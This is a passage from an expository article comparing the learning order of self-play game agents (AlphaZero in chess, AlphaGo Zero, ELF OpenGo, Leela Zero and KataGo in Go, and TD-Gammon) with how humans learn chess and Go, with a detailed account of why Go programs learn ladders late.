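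They also trained probes to read chess concepts from the network at different rating settings. As the rating rose, it became easier to read Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position and its bonuses and penalties for how well the pieces are placed. Whether the player has both bishops, or can capture the opponent's queen, was about equally readable at every level. The network can represent a queen capture and still predict that a weak player will miss it, so this result doesn't mean that beginners notice every chance to take a queen.

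Counting blunders by type and by player rating would give more direct evidence. It would test the claim in the Steps manual that tactics decide all beginners' games, and show which kinds of mistake players stop making first. Tang and colleagues call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points, but they use this category to check how well Maia-2 predicts bad moves.

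### Weak players, children and pupils

Maia-2 and the chess memory experiments compare players of different strengths rather than following individuals as they improve. If players rated 1,900 handle rook endings better than players rated 1,100, they may have learned to do so as they improved, or people with a talent for endings may be more likely to reach 1,900. Averages can also hide differences in the order in which people learn. If half of all players learn forks long before pins and the other half do the opposite, the average will wrongly suggest that players learn both at the same time.

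Children's play can change because they are growing up as well as because they are learning the game. In *Distinct Developmental Trajectories In The Cognitive Components Of Complex Planning*, Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues gave the four-in-a-row game to 156 people aged 8 to 25. Each played 35 games, so the age groups had equal practice in the experiment. Heuristic quality improved most between childhood and early adolescence, while planning depth kept increasing with age. Of the two, only heuristic quality predicted playing strength among 8- to 12-year-olds, and only planning depth did among adults.

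This suggests that people become good at judging positions before they learn to plan deeply, but the order describes development with age, not learning with practice. For example, the rate of attention lapses didn't change significantly with age, but it fell with practice among van Opheusden and colleagues' participants. Weak adult players are therefore a poor substitute for children, and an agent that resembled one group might not resemble the other. Ma and colleagues also tested each person at only one age, so they didn't observe anyone going through the sequence.

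People learn chess and Go partly in the order they are taught. A child in a Dutch chess club may learn to use a queen fork before a discovered attack because the fork is easier, or because the club taught it weeks earlier. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could teach forks first to one group and discovered attacks first to another, then test both skills after equal practice.

| Claim about order | What supports it |
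|---|---|
| Chess players learn forks before pins, and pins before discovered attacks | Teaching tradition only |
| Chess players learn tactics before positional play | Teaching tradition, and trainers' judgement of what decides beginners' games |
| Go players learn ladders before opening strategy and accurate endgame counting | Teaching tradition only |
| Stronger chess players remember more of a real position | Measurement: comparison of players of different strengths |
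| Practice brings deeper planning and fewer lapses of attention | Measurement: the same people over time, in four-in-a-row only |
| Good judgement of positions develops before deep planning | Measurement: comparison of age groups, in four-in-a-row only |
| Players find the best move in more chess positions as their rating rises | Measurement: a model trained on games by players of different ratings |

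## Which parts of self-play learning follow the human order?

The human order in chess and Go is coarse and comes mostly from teaching tradition, so a self-play agent can match it only coarsely. Even so, some agents have matched parts of it without a teacher. The most detailed evidence comes from AlphaZero's chess training, and the evidence from Go and backgammon is thinner.

### Material first

The clearest sequence in AlphaZero's training comes from the formula that McGrath and colleagues fitted to its value output at each checkpoint:

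v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

The list c contains a position's scores on several concepts, such as how far one side is ahead in material. Each concept has a weight in the list w, and b is a constant. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1, the range of the network's value output. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that brought v̂ closest to that output over 100,000 positions, then checked the fit on 30,000 more. If a weight rises from zero during training, the concept has begun to predict the agent's evaluations.

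The scores came from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules. It separately scores material, king safety, threats, mobility, space (safe squares near the centre for a player's knights and bishops) and imbalance (good combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops). McGrath and colleagues divided each score by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between positions, to compare the weights.

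Suppose White is one standard deviation ahead in material and one behind in mobility. With a weight of 1 for material and 0 for everything else, the formula gives tanh(1) = 0.76. If the weight for mobility then rises to 0.2, the result falls to tanh(0.8) = 0.66, because White's lower mobility now offsets some of the extra material.

Material emerged first, at about 16,000 steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Space emerged later, and its weight stayed low. Imbalance contributed almost nothing. McGrath and colleagues point out that human beginners also start with material.

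The known agreement comes down to two points, that material comes first and that threats come before space. Without imbalance, there are five concepts (material, king safety, threats, mobility and space), which form ten pairs. Three pairs are ties, because king safety, threats and mobility appear at about the same time. Material comes first in four of the other seven, so those four count as one point of agreement. In two more, king safety and mobility come before space, but nobody has established whether people learn them in that order. In the last pair, threats come before space, which fits the tradition of teaching tactics before positional play.

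The dates are also approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, McGrath and colleagues write that mobility began to affect the agent's value output between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the same period in which the agent largely learned the importance of material.

In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues fitted the formula using only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The resulting piece values settled near the conventional ones after 128,000 steps, well after threats and king safety had begun to matter. Human beginners usually learn these in the opposite order, since a teacher can tell them in the first lesson that a rook is worth five pawns. The agent therefore follows the human order in learning that extra pieces help, but not in learning their exact values. The training schedule may also partly explain why the values settled so late. After 100,000 steps,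 the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, to a tenth of its starting level. Smaller updates would tend to steady the values whatever the agent was learning.

### Concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues probed the network's activations for 93 concepts from Stockfish and 116 they wrote themselves, including forks, pins and various pawn patterns. They drew positions from 100,000 human games and trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions.

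Each of the network's 20 main layers produces 16,384 activations, written z. For a concept with a numerical score c, the probe predicts w · z + b, and its training minimises this quantity over N positions:

(1/N) Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

The probe is trained to minimize its average squared error plus a penalty that grows with the size of its weights, scaled by a constant λ. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. Without this limit, the probe might compute the concept itself from scattered information about piece positions, and its success would reveal little about the network.

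Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position from the network's activations. Their accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² exceeded 0.75 after the tenth layer. Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, about when the value output began to reflect king safety and threats. The policy settled on recognisable openings between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The probes therefore show rapid learning in the first few per cent of training followed by long refinement, so the concepts learned in that early period are hard to rank by when they appeared.

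McGrath and colleagues used the same positions from human games at every checkpoint, so any change in a probe's accuracy must come from the network. But the early checkpoints played crude games that probably looked little like these positions. The probes measure how well those checkpoints represented human chess, which may differ from how well they represented the positions in their own games.

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probes on a second training run and got similar results. They did not report repeating the value analysis, which provides the clearest evidence that material comes first.

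Even experiments that alter the positions would not always show which of several correlated concepts the network uses. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack and can itself be captured. If researchers move the queen out of danger, they put the king in check, which changes two concepts at once. If the network's output then changes, they cannot tell which concept was responsible.

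It is hard to tell when the agent learns pawn concepts. They make up a disproportionate share of the concepts that the probes read poorly, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the sparsity penalty, since boards usually have more pawns than other pieces and a sparse probe can use information about only some of them. Pawn structure appears in the third workbook of the Steps Method, so the probes can't reliably show when the agent learns an important part of the human syllabus.

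The bishop pair shows that the point in training when a concept emerges may be a poor guide to its difficulty. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a study of a different chess network, notes that in McGrath and colleagues' plots this concept is clearest very late in training. Yet a novice can check in a few seconds whether a player still has both bishops. Presumably the information became easier to read from the network late in training because the network had found a use for it. The comparable point for people would be when they learn what the pair is worth, which is a positional judgement and probably comes late for them too.

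A larger limitation is that people chose all the concepts. If AlphaZero had first learned something that chess players have no name for, none of the 209 concepts would have shown it. McGrath and colleagues began to look for such knowledge by breaking the finished network's activations into 720 recurring patterns without using human labels. Some patterns corresponded to possible moves by one side or the other, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in 2022, reported "many strong correspondences" between human concepts and the network's representations. These correspondences show that AlphaZero acquired human concepts, but it could have acquired them in almost any order.

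### Kramnik's comparison of checkpoints

Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, judged the agent's progress from its games. McGrath and colleagues had successive checkpoints play each other and gave him a random sample of 100 games from each pairing. He wrote his assessments before seeing the other results, so the probes and the value analysis could not have influenced him.

| Checkpoints (training steps) | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
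|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | The earlier version misjudges material in complex positions and loses pieces in bad exchanges. The later one has a solid grasp of material. |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | The earlier version underestimates its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimates its own attacks. |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | The later version judges much better which attacks will succeed. It sometimes accepts sacrificed pieces, defends well and wins with the extra material. |

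Kramnik, like the value analysis, found that the agent learned about material before king safety. King safety began to affect the value output at about 32,000 steps, but the version from that point still misjudged attacks, and Kramnik saw two further improvements in later versions. He found less difference between the last two versions in positional play and endgames. He also said the agent seemed to learn tactical skills before positional ones.

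However, the stronger player may also have learned skills that didn't decide the game. If the 16,000-step version keeps losing pieces in exchanges, its games are decided before a difference in king safety can matter. The Steps manual similarly claims that tactics decide children's games, whatever else the children know. Kramnik's comparison might therefore show the order in which weaknesses stopped deciding games, which could differ from the order in which the agent learned the skills.

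His assessments also stop at 128,000 steps, about an eighth of the way through training, and compare the agent only with itself. To find out whether human players improve in the same order, an expert would have to study games between people of neighbouring ratings in the same way, preferably without knowing which games were human.

### From capture to territory in Go

Silver and colleagues published three Go games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself at different points in its three-day training run. After three hours, it captured stones greedily, which they compared to how a human beginner plays. After 19 hours, its play showed the fundamentals of life-and-death, territory and influence (the effect stones have on the empty area around them). The game at 70 hours was balanced, with several battles and a complicated ko, and White won by half a point.

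This progression largely matches the order in which people are taught Go, although the agent learned ladders far later than people do. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* describes greedy capturing as a phase that most human beginners go through, but cites no study of beginners. The comparison is plausible, and Go teachers would probably recognise it, but it is a judgement about one game by the agent's developers, who knew how long it had been training.

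Three games also can't show when the agent learned a skill. The second game shows only that AlphaGo Zero knew the fundamentals of life-and-death by 19 hours. The Economist reports that it was playing at the level of an advanced professional after one day, only five hours later. A person approaching that level would have known those fundamentals for years, and the agent had very likely also learned them well before 19 hours. The order is more certain than the times, since the many greedy captures in the three-hour game suggest that the agent did not yet weigh captures against territory.

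The agents' greedy focus on captures may come from Go itself. A capture removes the opponent's stones and leaves empty points that the capturing player can often keep. It affects the score immediately, whereas influence helps only if the player later turns it into territory or a successful attack. An agent whose opponent plays almost as randomly as it does has little chance to benefit from a long-term plan, so captures should be among the first things that help it win.

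### Opening, middle game and endgame

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) built an open-source version of AlphaZero for Go and tried to measure the agent's progress instead of judging it from sample games. They asked whether the agent learned different stages of the game at different rates.

A self-play agent that uses search might be expected to learn the endgame first. Its network starts out random and gives the search no useful guidance, but in the last few moves the search can reach the end of the game and use the actual score. Once the network has learned good final moves, the search can use that knowledge a few moves earlier, and learning should spread backwards to the opening. People need not learn in this order, because a teacher can explain an opening principle before the pupil has finished a game.

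To test this, Tian and colleagues measured how often the agent's preferred move matched the professional's in 1,000 games from 2011 to 2015. They did so separately for moves 1 to 60, 61 to 120 and 121 to 180, which they treated as the opening, middle game and endgame. They also compared the agent's moves with those of an earlier version of their program that had won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

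The middle game and endgame improved at almost the same rate. The opening lagged slightly, which Tian and colleagues traced to a period early in training when the network fitted too closely to its recent games. They concluded that knowledge spread only weakly backwards from the end of the game. They suggested that the network quickly learns the correct moves in easy situations, at any stage of the game, and then concentrates on the difficult ones.

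This counts against a machine-like order that runs from the endgame back to the opening, but it is only indirect evidence for the human order. Go teachers leave both opening strategy and accurate endgame counting until later. Learning the opening slowly fits that order, but learning the endgame as quickly as the middle game fits it less well. However, the measure doesn't isolate counting, because Go games typically last hundreds of moves, so moves 121 to 180 include plenty of fighting, and a player can find an obvious endgame move without knowing the score.

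Matching professionals is also an imperfect measure of skill. Several opening moves may be equally good, so a strong agent can disagree with a professional without making a mistake. Across all stages, the match rate levelled off at about 46% after 125,000 training steps, while the agent kept getting stronger for roughly a million more. Researchers could apply the same measure to amateurs of different ranks to see whether people's openings lag too.

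### Backgammon without tree search

AlphaZero-style chess and Go agents share an algorithm, which might explain any agreement between them. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, is a useful comparison because it learned differently. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces, called checkers, in opposite directions around a track. If an opposing checker lands on a lone checker, or blot, the blot has to start again from the far end. Two or more checkers together hold a point, where the opponent can't land.

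Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a small network that took in a position and predicted the result. In training, it played both sides by choosing whichever legal move led to the position it scored highest. It didn't use a tree search or learn a policy. After each move, it adjusted its weights w by this amount:

Δw = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the network's prediction after t moves, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The sum runs over all the predictions so far, and ∇Yₖ is the direction in which the weights must change to raise prediction k. If the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and then, one move later, a 60% chance, the update raises its estimate for the earlier position and, by smaller amounts, for the positions before that. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly these amounts shrink for earlier positions. At the end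 of the game, the result replaces the next prediction.

Tesauro's backgammon network at first played so aimlessly that its games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. In its first few thousand games, it learned to hit blots, avoid leaving its own, build new points and take as many checkers as possible off the board at the end. It learned more sophisticated concepts after several tens of thousands of games. Tesauro calls the early skills elementary. A backgammon teacher might well begin with them too, but Tesauro didn't compare the network's sequence with how people learn.

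According to Tesauro, the simple strategy that the network learned early on was already better than typical human beginners' play. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's leading backgammon players, wrote to him that the program "learns from experience pretty much the same way" as people do. But Woolsey had analysed the play of the developed program, so his remark isn't evidence about the order in which it learned.

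Tesauro explains the order by the mathematical form of the concepts, without reference to human learners. All the early concepts, such as "blots are bad" and "points are good", can be expressed by a linear function of the board, which gives each feature a fixed value and adds the values up. A linear function cannot represent how a point's value depends on where the other checkers are. For example, holding the 7 point, just outside a player's home area, is useful while several checkers still have to come home, because it blocks the opponent and gives those checkers somewhere to land. Once all the others are home, it becomes a liability. The network learned the linear part of the evaluation first and such exceptions later, which Tesauro says is common when networks are trained on complex tasks.

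### Simple and useful concepts

Tesauro's explanation may also apply to AlphaZero. Its input has a separate grid for each type of piece, so material is a linear function of the input, a sum of the pieces with a fixed value for each type. Threats, mobility and king safety depend on the pieces' relative positions, and they take more of the network to compute. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so following a bishop's diagonal across the board takes several layers. The network could learn material first because it is the easiest of these concepts to compute.

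Tesauro doubted that linear concepts would be as useful in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on its surroundings. He thought that a purely linear evaluation might play substantially worse than a beginner. Even if it did, a network could still learn such an evaluation first. This is consistent with Kramnik's finding that AlphaZero, after 16,000 training steps, had a crude sense of material and misjudged complex positions.

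Material may also come first because it predicts results most directly. When both sides make frequent mistakes, an extra queen is a great advantage, while a slightly safer king rarely decides the game. Any learner that tries to predict the winner should discover this early. A person who kept track of wins and losses should too, but most people don't need to because someone tells them what the pieces are worth.

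In ordinary chess, material is both easy to compute and highly predictive of the result, so we can't tell from AlphaZero's learning order which property leads it to learn material first. Researchers could train the agent on a version of chess where material is a weaker guide to the result, such as one where a player can win by giving check three times. If the agent learned king safety first, usefulness for predicting the result would probably explain the order. If it still learned material first, ease of computation would be the better explanation. Either result could occur without the agent learning in a specifically human way.

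In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that simple and complex concepts developed in parallel, which is evidence against a simple-to-complex order. They nevertheless describe their results as similar to those in chess. The Hex and chess findings are compatible if most concepts develop together and material is an exception, as the burst of learning at around 32,000 steps in chess suggests.

These results date from 1995 to 2022, and more recent research has mostly addressed related questions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) trace chess concepts through the layers of fully trained networks, which shows where a network represents them but not when it learned them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows an agent through training, but that agent did not learn by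 self-play. The researchers trained new probes every million steps for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training steps. The probes became able to read planning-related concepts mostly early on and then improved slightly, much like the early burst and slow refinement in AlphaZero.

The newest work also gives a theoretical reason to expect agents to learn simple skills first. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) study regret, the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of the best possible. Their theory predicts that an agent will begin with simple, high-regret behaviour and move in stages to complex, low-regret behaviour. They confirmed this in a gridworld, a small artificial environment made of squares, where regret fell sharply at the same points in training as their measure of complexity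 rose. They did not test self-play. If their result also holds there, agents should tend to learn simple strategies before complex ones in any game, and would match the human order wherever people also start with simple strategies.

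## Why do self-play Go programs learn ladders late?

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, even though they seem simple. A ladder repeats one idea, and Go teachers introduce it soon after capture. Other programs still misjudged ladders after becoming strong enough to beat professionals.

### How a ladder works

In the diagram below, X is a black stone that White wants to capture, and each O is a white stone. White plays the odd-numbered moves and Black plays the even-numbered ones.

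```
7  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6  .  .  .  7  .  .  .
5  .  .  3  6  8  .  .
4  .  O  2  4  5  .  .
3  .  O  X  1  .  .  .
2  .  .  O  .  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The black stone at c3 starts with two liberties, d3 and c4. White 1 fills d3 and threatens to capture the stone. Black 2 extends to c4, and the chain has two liberties again, c5 and d4. White 3 must be at c5, which leaves Black only d4. If White played d4 instead, Black would extend to c5, have three liberties, and escape. White 5 and White 7 follow the same pattern on alternate sides, so Black has a single liberty after every white move. The chain zigzags up the diagonal until it reaches the edge of the board. Points on the edge have fewer neighbours, so Black's last extension leaves only one liberty, and White fills it and captures the whole chain.

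Now suppose Black already had a stone at f6. After Black 8, White fills f5 and Black extends to e6, which joins the chain to the stone at f6. The chain now has three liberties (e7, f7 and g6). White cannot reduce these to one in a single move, so the chain escapes. White's own stones are now vulnerable, because Black can play at e3 and threaten to capture d3 and e4 at the same time. Go players call the stone at f6 a ladder breaker.

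The breaker can be much further away, because a ladder can run from one corner almost to the opposite one. A black stone near the far end reverses the result and changes the right move, even though the stones around the start look the same. A defender who runs when the ladder works only gives the attacker more stones to capture, and an attacker who gives chase when it fails ends up with a long line of weak stones. Both players therefore need to know how the ladder will end before it begins.

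### The programs' record

Silver and colleagues list the concepts that AlphaGo Zero discovered, including openings, endgame play, capturing races and territory. They note with surprise that it understood ladders only "much later in training". They don't give a time or measurement for this, although they give times for several corner sequences. If they are right, the agent learned several free pairs in the opposite order from people, who usually learn ladders before opening strategy and accurate endgame play.

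Tian and colleagues measured ladder play in their own program, ELF OpenGo. They collected 100 games containing ladders from a server where an early version of the program had played, and took the decisive position from each. They rotated and reflected each position to produce eight versions, then recorded how often the program chose a mistaken move at different points in training.

Tian and colleagues plot the error rate as a curve and quote no percentages. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed fixed, got worse after they cut it at 500,000 and 1,000,000 training steps, and then recovered. There is no single date when the agent learned a skill that comes and goes, because it may reach a given standard long before it can maintain it. ELF OpenGo still made ladder mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally helped but did not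 eliminate them, and Tian and colleagues concluded that the program never fully mastered ladders.

Tian and colleagues took their ladder positions from a server for Go programs, so the positions may be harder than those in a beginner's book, and they did not test human beginners on them. The weakness also hurt the program's results surprisingly little. The early version won 20 games against top professionals, although its predicted chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly during those games, which Tian and colleagues partly attribute to ladders.

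Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero that volunteers helped to train, has a more detailed record. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the amateur player xela tested seven of its networks on one working ladder and one broken ladder, with 2,000 simulations per position. The networks grew from 5 blocks to 40 during the project, with two layers in each block. The table shows the policy's probability of starting each ladder and the program's choice in the broken case after searching.

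| Network | Blocks | Policy, working ladder | Policy, broken ladder | Choice in the broken case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | Avoids the ladder |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | Avoids the ladder |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | Avoids the ladder |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | Starts the ladder |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | Starts the ladder |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | Starts the ladder |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | Avoids the ladder |

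The first six policies give almost the same probability to both ladders, so they show no sign of distinguishing them. Network 45 avoided both the working ladder and the broken one, so avoiding the broken one doesn't show that it could tell them apart. It had already trained on about a million and a half games and, according to xela, could challenge strong amateurs. Networks 57 and 91 got both positions right with search. The next three networks were larger but got the broken ladder wrong.

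This test covers only two positions, which also differ in several stones away from the ladder. Another player in the thread pointed out that network 258 might associate certain corner stones with broken ladders, and suggested moving the breaker one point at a time. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, ran a better-controlled test of a 40-block Leela Zero network, using 50 pairs of boards with and without a breaker. Without search, the policy gave the ladder move a probability of 39.7% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one (averaged on a logarithmic scale). The largest network could therefore judge at least some ladders without search.

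Leela Zero's history is an imperfect guide to when a pure self-play agent would learn ladders. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that bugs slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's training, and that it later learned partly from games played by ELF networks.

### What self-play games teach about ladders

In October 2017, soon after DeepMind published its results, a contributor to the Computer-go mailing list suggested that ladders might not matter much when the opponent doesn't understand them either. If neither copy of the agent can tell whether a ladder works, the result of a decisive ladder is practically random. A contributor to the forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck* likewise argued that a small network doesn't need to avoid a ladder that its opponent cannot read.

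The length of a ladder makes this worse. In a ladder across the whole board, the attacker has to choose the correct side about 30 times. An attacker who chose correctly nine times out of ten would get all 30 right only about 4% of the time. In early games, the defender would therefore often escape from a working ladder, and training on those games would do little to make the value reflect whether the path was clear.

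The mailing-list contributor also thought that ladders offer no easy cases to build on, unlike life-and-death, where a player can start with small groups and move on to larger ones. This is only partly true, because a stone near the edge can run for only a few moves, which makes the ladder short. A player can learn the alternating pattern of attack from short ladders, but not the need to look for a breaker on the other side of the board. An agent that learns to judge short ladders from the nearby stones may apply the same habit to long ones, where it fails.

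Some anecdotal evidence supports this. In the thread that xela started, one player recalled that Leela Zero's networks around number 157 tended to play as if ladders worked, while ELF tended to play as if they didn't. These opposite habits suggest that each program had learned a default answer that was right often enough.

Ladders may also become too rare to learn from as play improves. Once both players can usually tell whether a ladder works, the attacker doesn't start ones that fail and the defender doesn't run from ones that work, so long ladder sequences disappear from the games. Du found that the 40-block network judged ladders much worse when more of the ladder was already on the board than in the main test, and thinks this is because players almost never play ladders out. But the network also did much worse when less of the ladder was on the board, which is harder to explain by rarity.

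The two accounts apply to different periods. Early in training, ladders may be common, but the game results are noisy. Later, the agent plays well enough for the results to be informative, but long ladders are rare. An agent can learn ladders from the games in between, and might lose the skill again if such games stop appearing. That would fit the fluctuations in ELF OpenGo's ladder skill, although the skill dropped after cuts in the learning rate, which may have been the cause instead.

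Equally weak opponents cannot fully explain the delay. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional 10-block network on a million games between strong amateurs, who can read ladders and whose results were not random. The network recognised ladders with only 59.15% accuracy. The rarity of ladders could still explain this, since strong amateurs also avoid playing them out.

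### How far the search can read

Tree search ought to help, because it can play the ladder out in advance. Whether it gets to the end depends on how many simulations it has and how it divides them. Suppose that a search has N simulations and that, at every ply (one move by one player), a share f of the visits follows the right move. After d plies, N·fᵈ visits remain on the correct line. The line runs out when only one visit is left, at a depth of

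d = ln N / ln(1/f)

A search with 1,600 simulations gets about 11 plies deep if half the visits at each position go to the right move, and about 33 plies deep if 80% do.

| Share of visits on the right move | Depth with 1,600 simulations | Depth with 6,400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 plies | 13 plies |
| 80% | 33 plies | 39 plies |
| 90% | 70 plies | 83 plies |

A ladder right across the board takes about 60 moves to read, according to xela, so 1,600 simulations would reach the end only if about 88% of visits followed the right move at every ply. Four times as many simulations would read just two plies further if 50% of visits followed the right move at each ply, and six further if 80% did. This may be why the larger search helped ELF OpenGo but didn't eliminate its mistakes. A more accurate policy helps far more than a larger search.

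That creates a circular problem early in training. The policy learns by copying the search, but the search can reach the end of a long ladder only if the policy already gives most of its probability to the right moves. Until then, the policy learns little about long ladders from the search.

The calculation is simplified, because a real search changes how it divides its visits as it runs. A search also doesn't have to reach the end of the ladder if the value estimate is correct sooner. Some of Leela Zero's middle-sized networks searched only a few steps of the working ladder before evaluating it correctly, but network 91 had to search much further. One move before the end of the ladder, its value estimate still gave Black a 69% chance of winning, and after White's next move it gave White almost 100%.

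A search may also reach a good position deep in a ladder and still not choose the ladder's first move. Network 45 followed the working ladder far enough for its estimate of White's prospects to improve, but this had little effect on the average for the first move. When Xela ran the search for a million simulations, about 968,000 still went to a different move and only about 14,000 to the ladder.

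Network 116's mistake on the broken ladder had a different cause. It spent 1,852 of its 2,000 simulations on White's mistaken first move, but only 34 of these examined Black's escape. Those 34 followed the ladder partway and stopped at a position where the network's value estimate wrongly put White's chance of winning at 79%. More simulations would not necessarily have helped. In the same thread, a player called ez4u found a position in which a later network, number 266, missed that a ladder no longer worked. After 1.3 million simulations, it had tried the escaping move only three times.

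Limited search depth can therefore help explain why an agent is slow to learn ladders, but it explains a strong agent's mistakes less well. A strong agent's policy and value estimates may be confident enough to steer the search away from the line of play that would correct them.

### Whether the network can see across the board

AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero all used convolutional networks, which pass information across the board layer by layer, as AlphaZero's chess network does. The mailing-list contributor suggested this as another reason the programs learn ladders late.

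Small networks are limited in how far they can carry information across the board. A 3-by-3 convolution carries it one point in any direction, including diagonally, and each block contains two convolutions. Five blocks can carry information about 10 points, and six blocks about 12, but opposite corners of a 19-by-19 board are 18 points apart both horizontally and vertically. KataGo's *Extra Networks* (2025) warns that a 6-block network has too few layers to take in the whole board.

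But this limit alone cannot explain the delay, because it doesn't apply to the networks best known for learning ladders late. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run and ELF OpenGo's main run both used 20 blocks, which can carry information 40 points, more than twice the distance needed. Leela Zero's 10-, 15- and 20-block networks could also span the board, yet their policies still gave the broken ladder about the same probability as the working one.

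A network that can receive information from a distant stone still has to learn which distant stones matter. To find where the 40-block network had learned this, Du ran it on a board without a breaker and replaced some of its internal activations with those from the matching board that had one. Each block has 256 channels, or grids of activations, and replacing a single channel in the first five blocks moved the policy about 80% of the way to its output for a broken ladder. The signal appeared almost as soon as information from the breaker could reach the start of the ladder.

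So a trained network does not need dozens of layers to judge these ladders. The difficulty seems to be finding the solution during training. The network also has to learn it more than once, because its design does not treat ladders running towards different corners as the same. Du studied one direction in detail, and a follow-up project suggested that the network has a separate breaker signal for each of the other three.

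Ju and colleagues found evidence that network design matters. They replaced some of the convolutional blocks in their 10-block network with transformer blocks, which can relate any two points on the board directly. Trained on the same human games, the modified network reached 80.01% accuracy on ladders, compared with 59.15% for the original. Both networks could combine information from across the whole board, so the improvement probably came from making distant relations easier to learn. The result doesn't show how much sooner a self-play agent would learn ladders with such a network.

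### How people read ladders

A human beginner can learn ladders from a teacher instead of having to discover them from wins and losses. The teacher can play out one ladder, explain that the attacker must leave the chain with one liberty each time, and tell the pupil to look along the diagonal for a stone that would help the defender. The pupil can then apply this rule in all four directions, for as many steps as the board requires. Tian and colleagues write that beginners understand ladders after a few examples. They suspect that convolutional networks memorise particular situations instead.

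David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, draws a similar contrast in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He is talking about groups that form a closed loop, which Go programs also misjudge. He says people can often grasp the key idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need many examples covering many variations.

A pupil who is told the rule also doesn't need to lose to a strong opponent to learn that a breaker matters. But applying the rule on a crowded board is harder than understanding it, because stones near the diagonal may or may not interfere, and people make mistakes there too. The gap between people and agents is clearest for the simple ladders taught in a first lesson. Nobody has measured it for the difficult ladders that strong players face.

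### Programs that receive the answer

Many Go programs avoid the problem by working out ladders with a conventional routine and giving the network the result as part of its input. According to Du, programs from the original AlphaGo to KataGo have done this. A contributor to the forum discussion *Leela Zero progress thread* says AlphaGo Master, a version shortly before AlphaGo Zero, also had ladder inputs, and that DeepMind removed them to show that the program could learn everything for itself. Leela Zero copied that choice.

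Information about ladders may make little difference in an average position. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the first AlphaGo's policy to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted 57.0% of them with all its input features, and 55.7% with only the board and the previous moves. Ladders can account for only part of this difference, because it covers all the extra features together. But a ladder can decide a game even if very few positions contain one.

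KataGo learns from self-play, but its input marks the stones that a ladder can capture and the moves that would catch an opponent in one. When Wu trained a version without the Go-specific inputs, it needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. That version also lacked other aids, including counts of liberties and two small adjustments for the end of the game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ladder inputs.

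Ez4u's comparison is more direct evidence about ladders. In the position where Leela Zero's network 266 tried the escaping move three times in 1.3 million simulations, a 15-block KataGo network found the right continuation within 252 simulations. The two programs differ in many ways, and this is only one position, but the result suggests that a network can learn what a ladder is worth fairly easily once something else has worked out whether the ladder succeeds.

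Wu also gave KataGo layers that summarise the whole board in a single step, because convolution passes information along slowly. These layers supply averages and maximums, which describe the overall situation but don't directly indicate which diagonal a stone is on.

KataGo can still misread ladders, even though its network receives ladder information as input. A player in the forum thread *KataGo Ladder Blindness* describes a position in which a 40-block network recommended a losing ladder after more than 500,000 simulations, although the final network from an earlier training run handled it correctly. Later training can therefore introduce new blind spots. The ladder inputs also make KataGo a poor test of when an agent learns ladders, because they give the network much of the answer from the first training step onward.

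## Does self-play training repeat the history of chess and Go?

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, whereas teachers introduce them early. Researchers can also compare an agent's learning with the third human order, the order in which a whole community made its discoveries. McGrath and colleagues did this for chess by comparing the first moves AlphaZero preferred during training with those in five centuries of recorded games. Nearly all early players opened with the same move, and later players gradually took up others, while AlphaZero started with every first move and dropped most of them. In the 2021 version of the study, McGrath and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero "doesn't recapitulate human history". In the peer-reviewed version a year later, they claimed only that it does not do so "precisely".

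### The spread of first moves

White has 20 legal first moves. McGrath and colleagues measured how widely players spread their choices among them with entropy, written H:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

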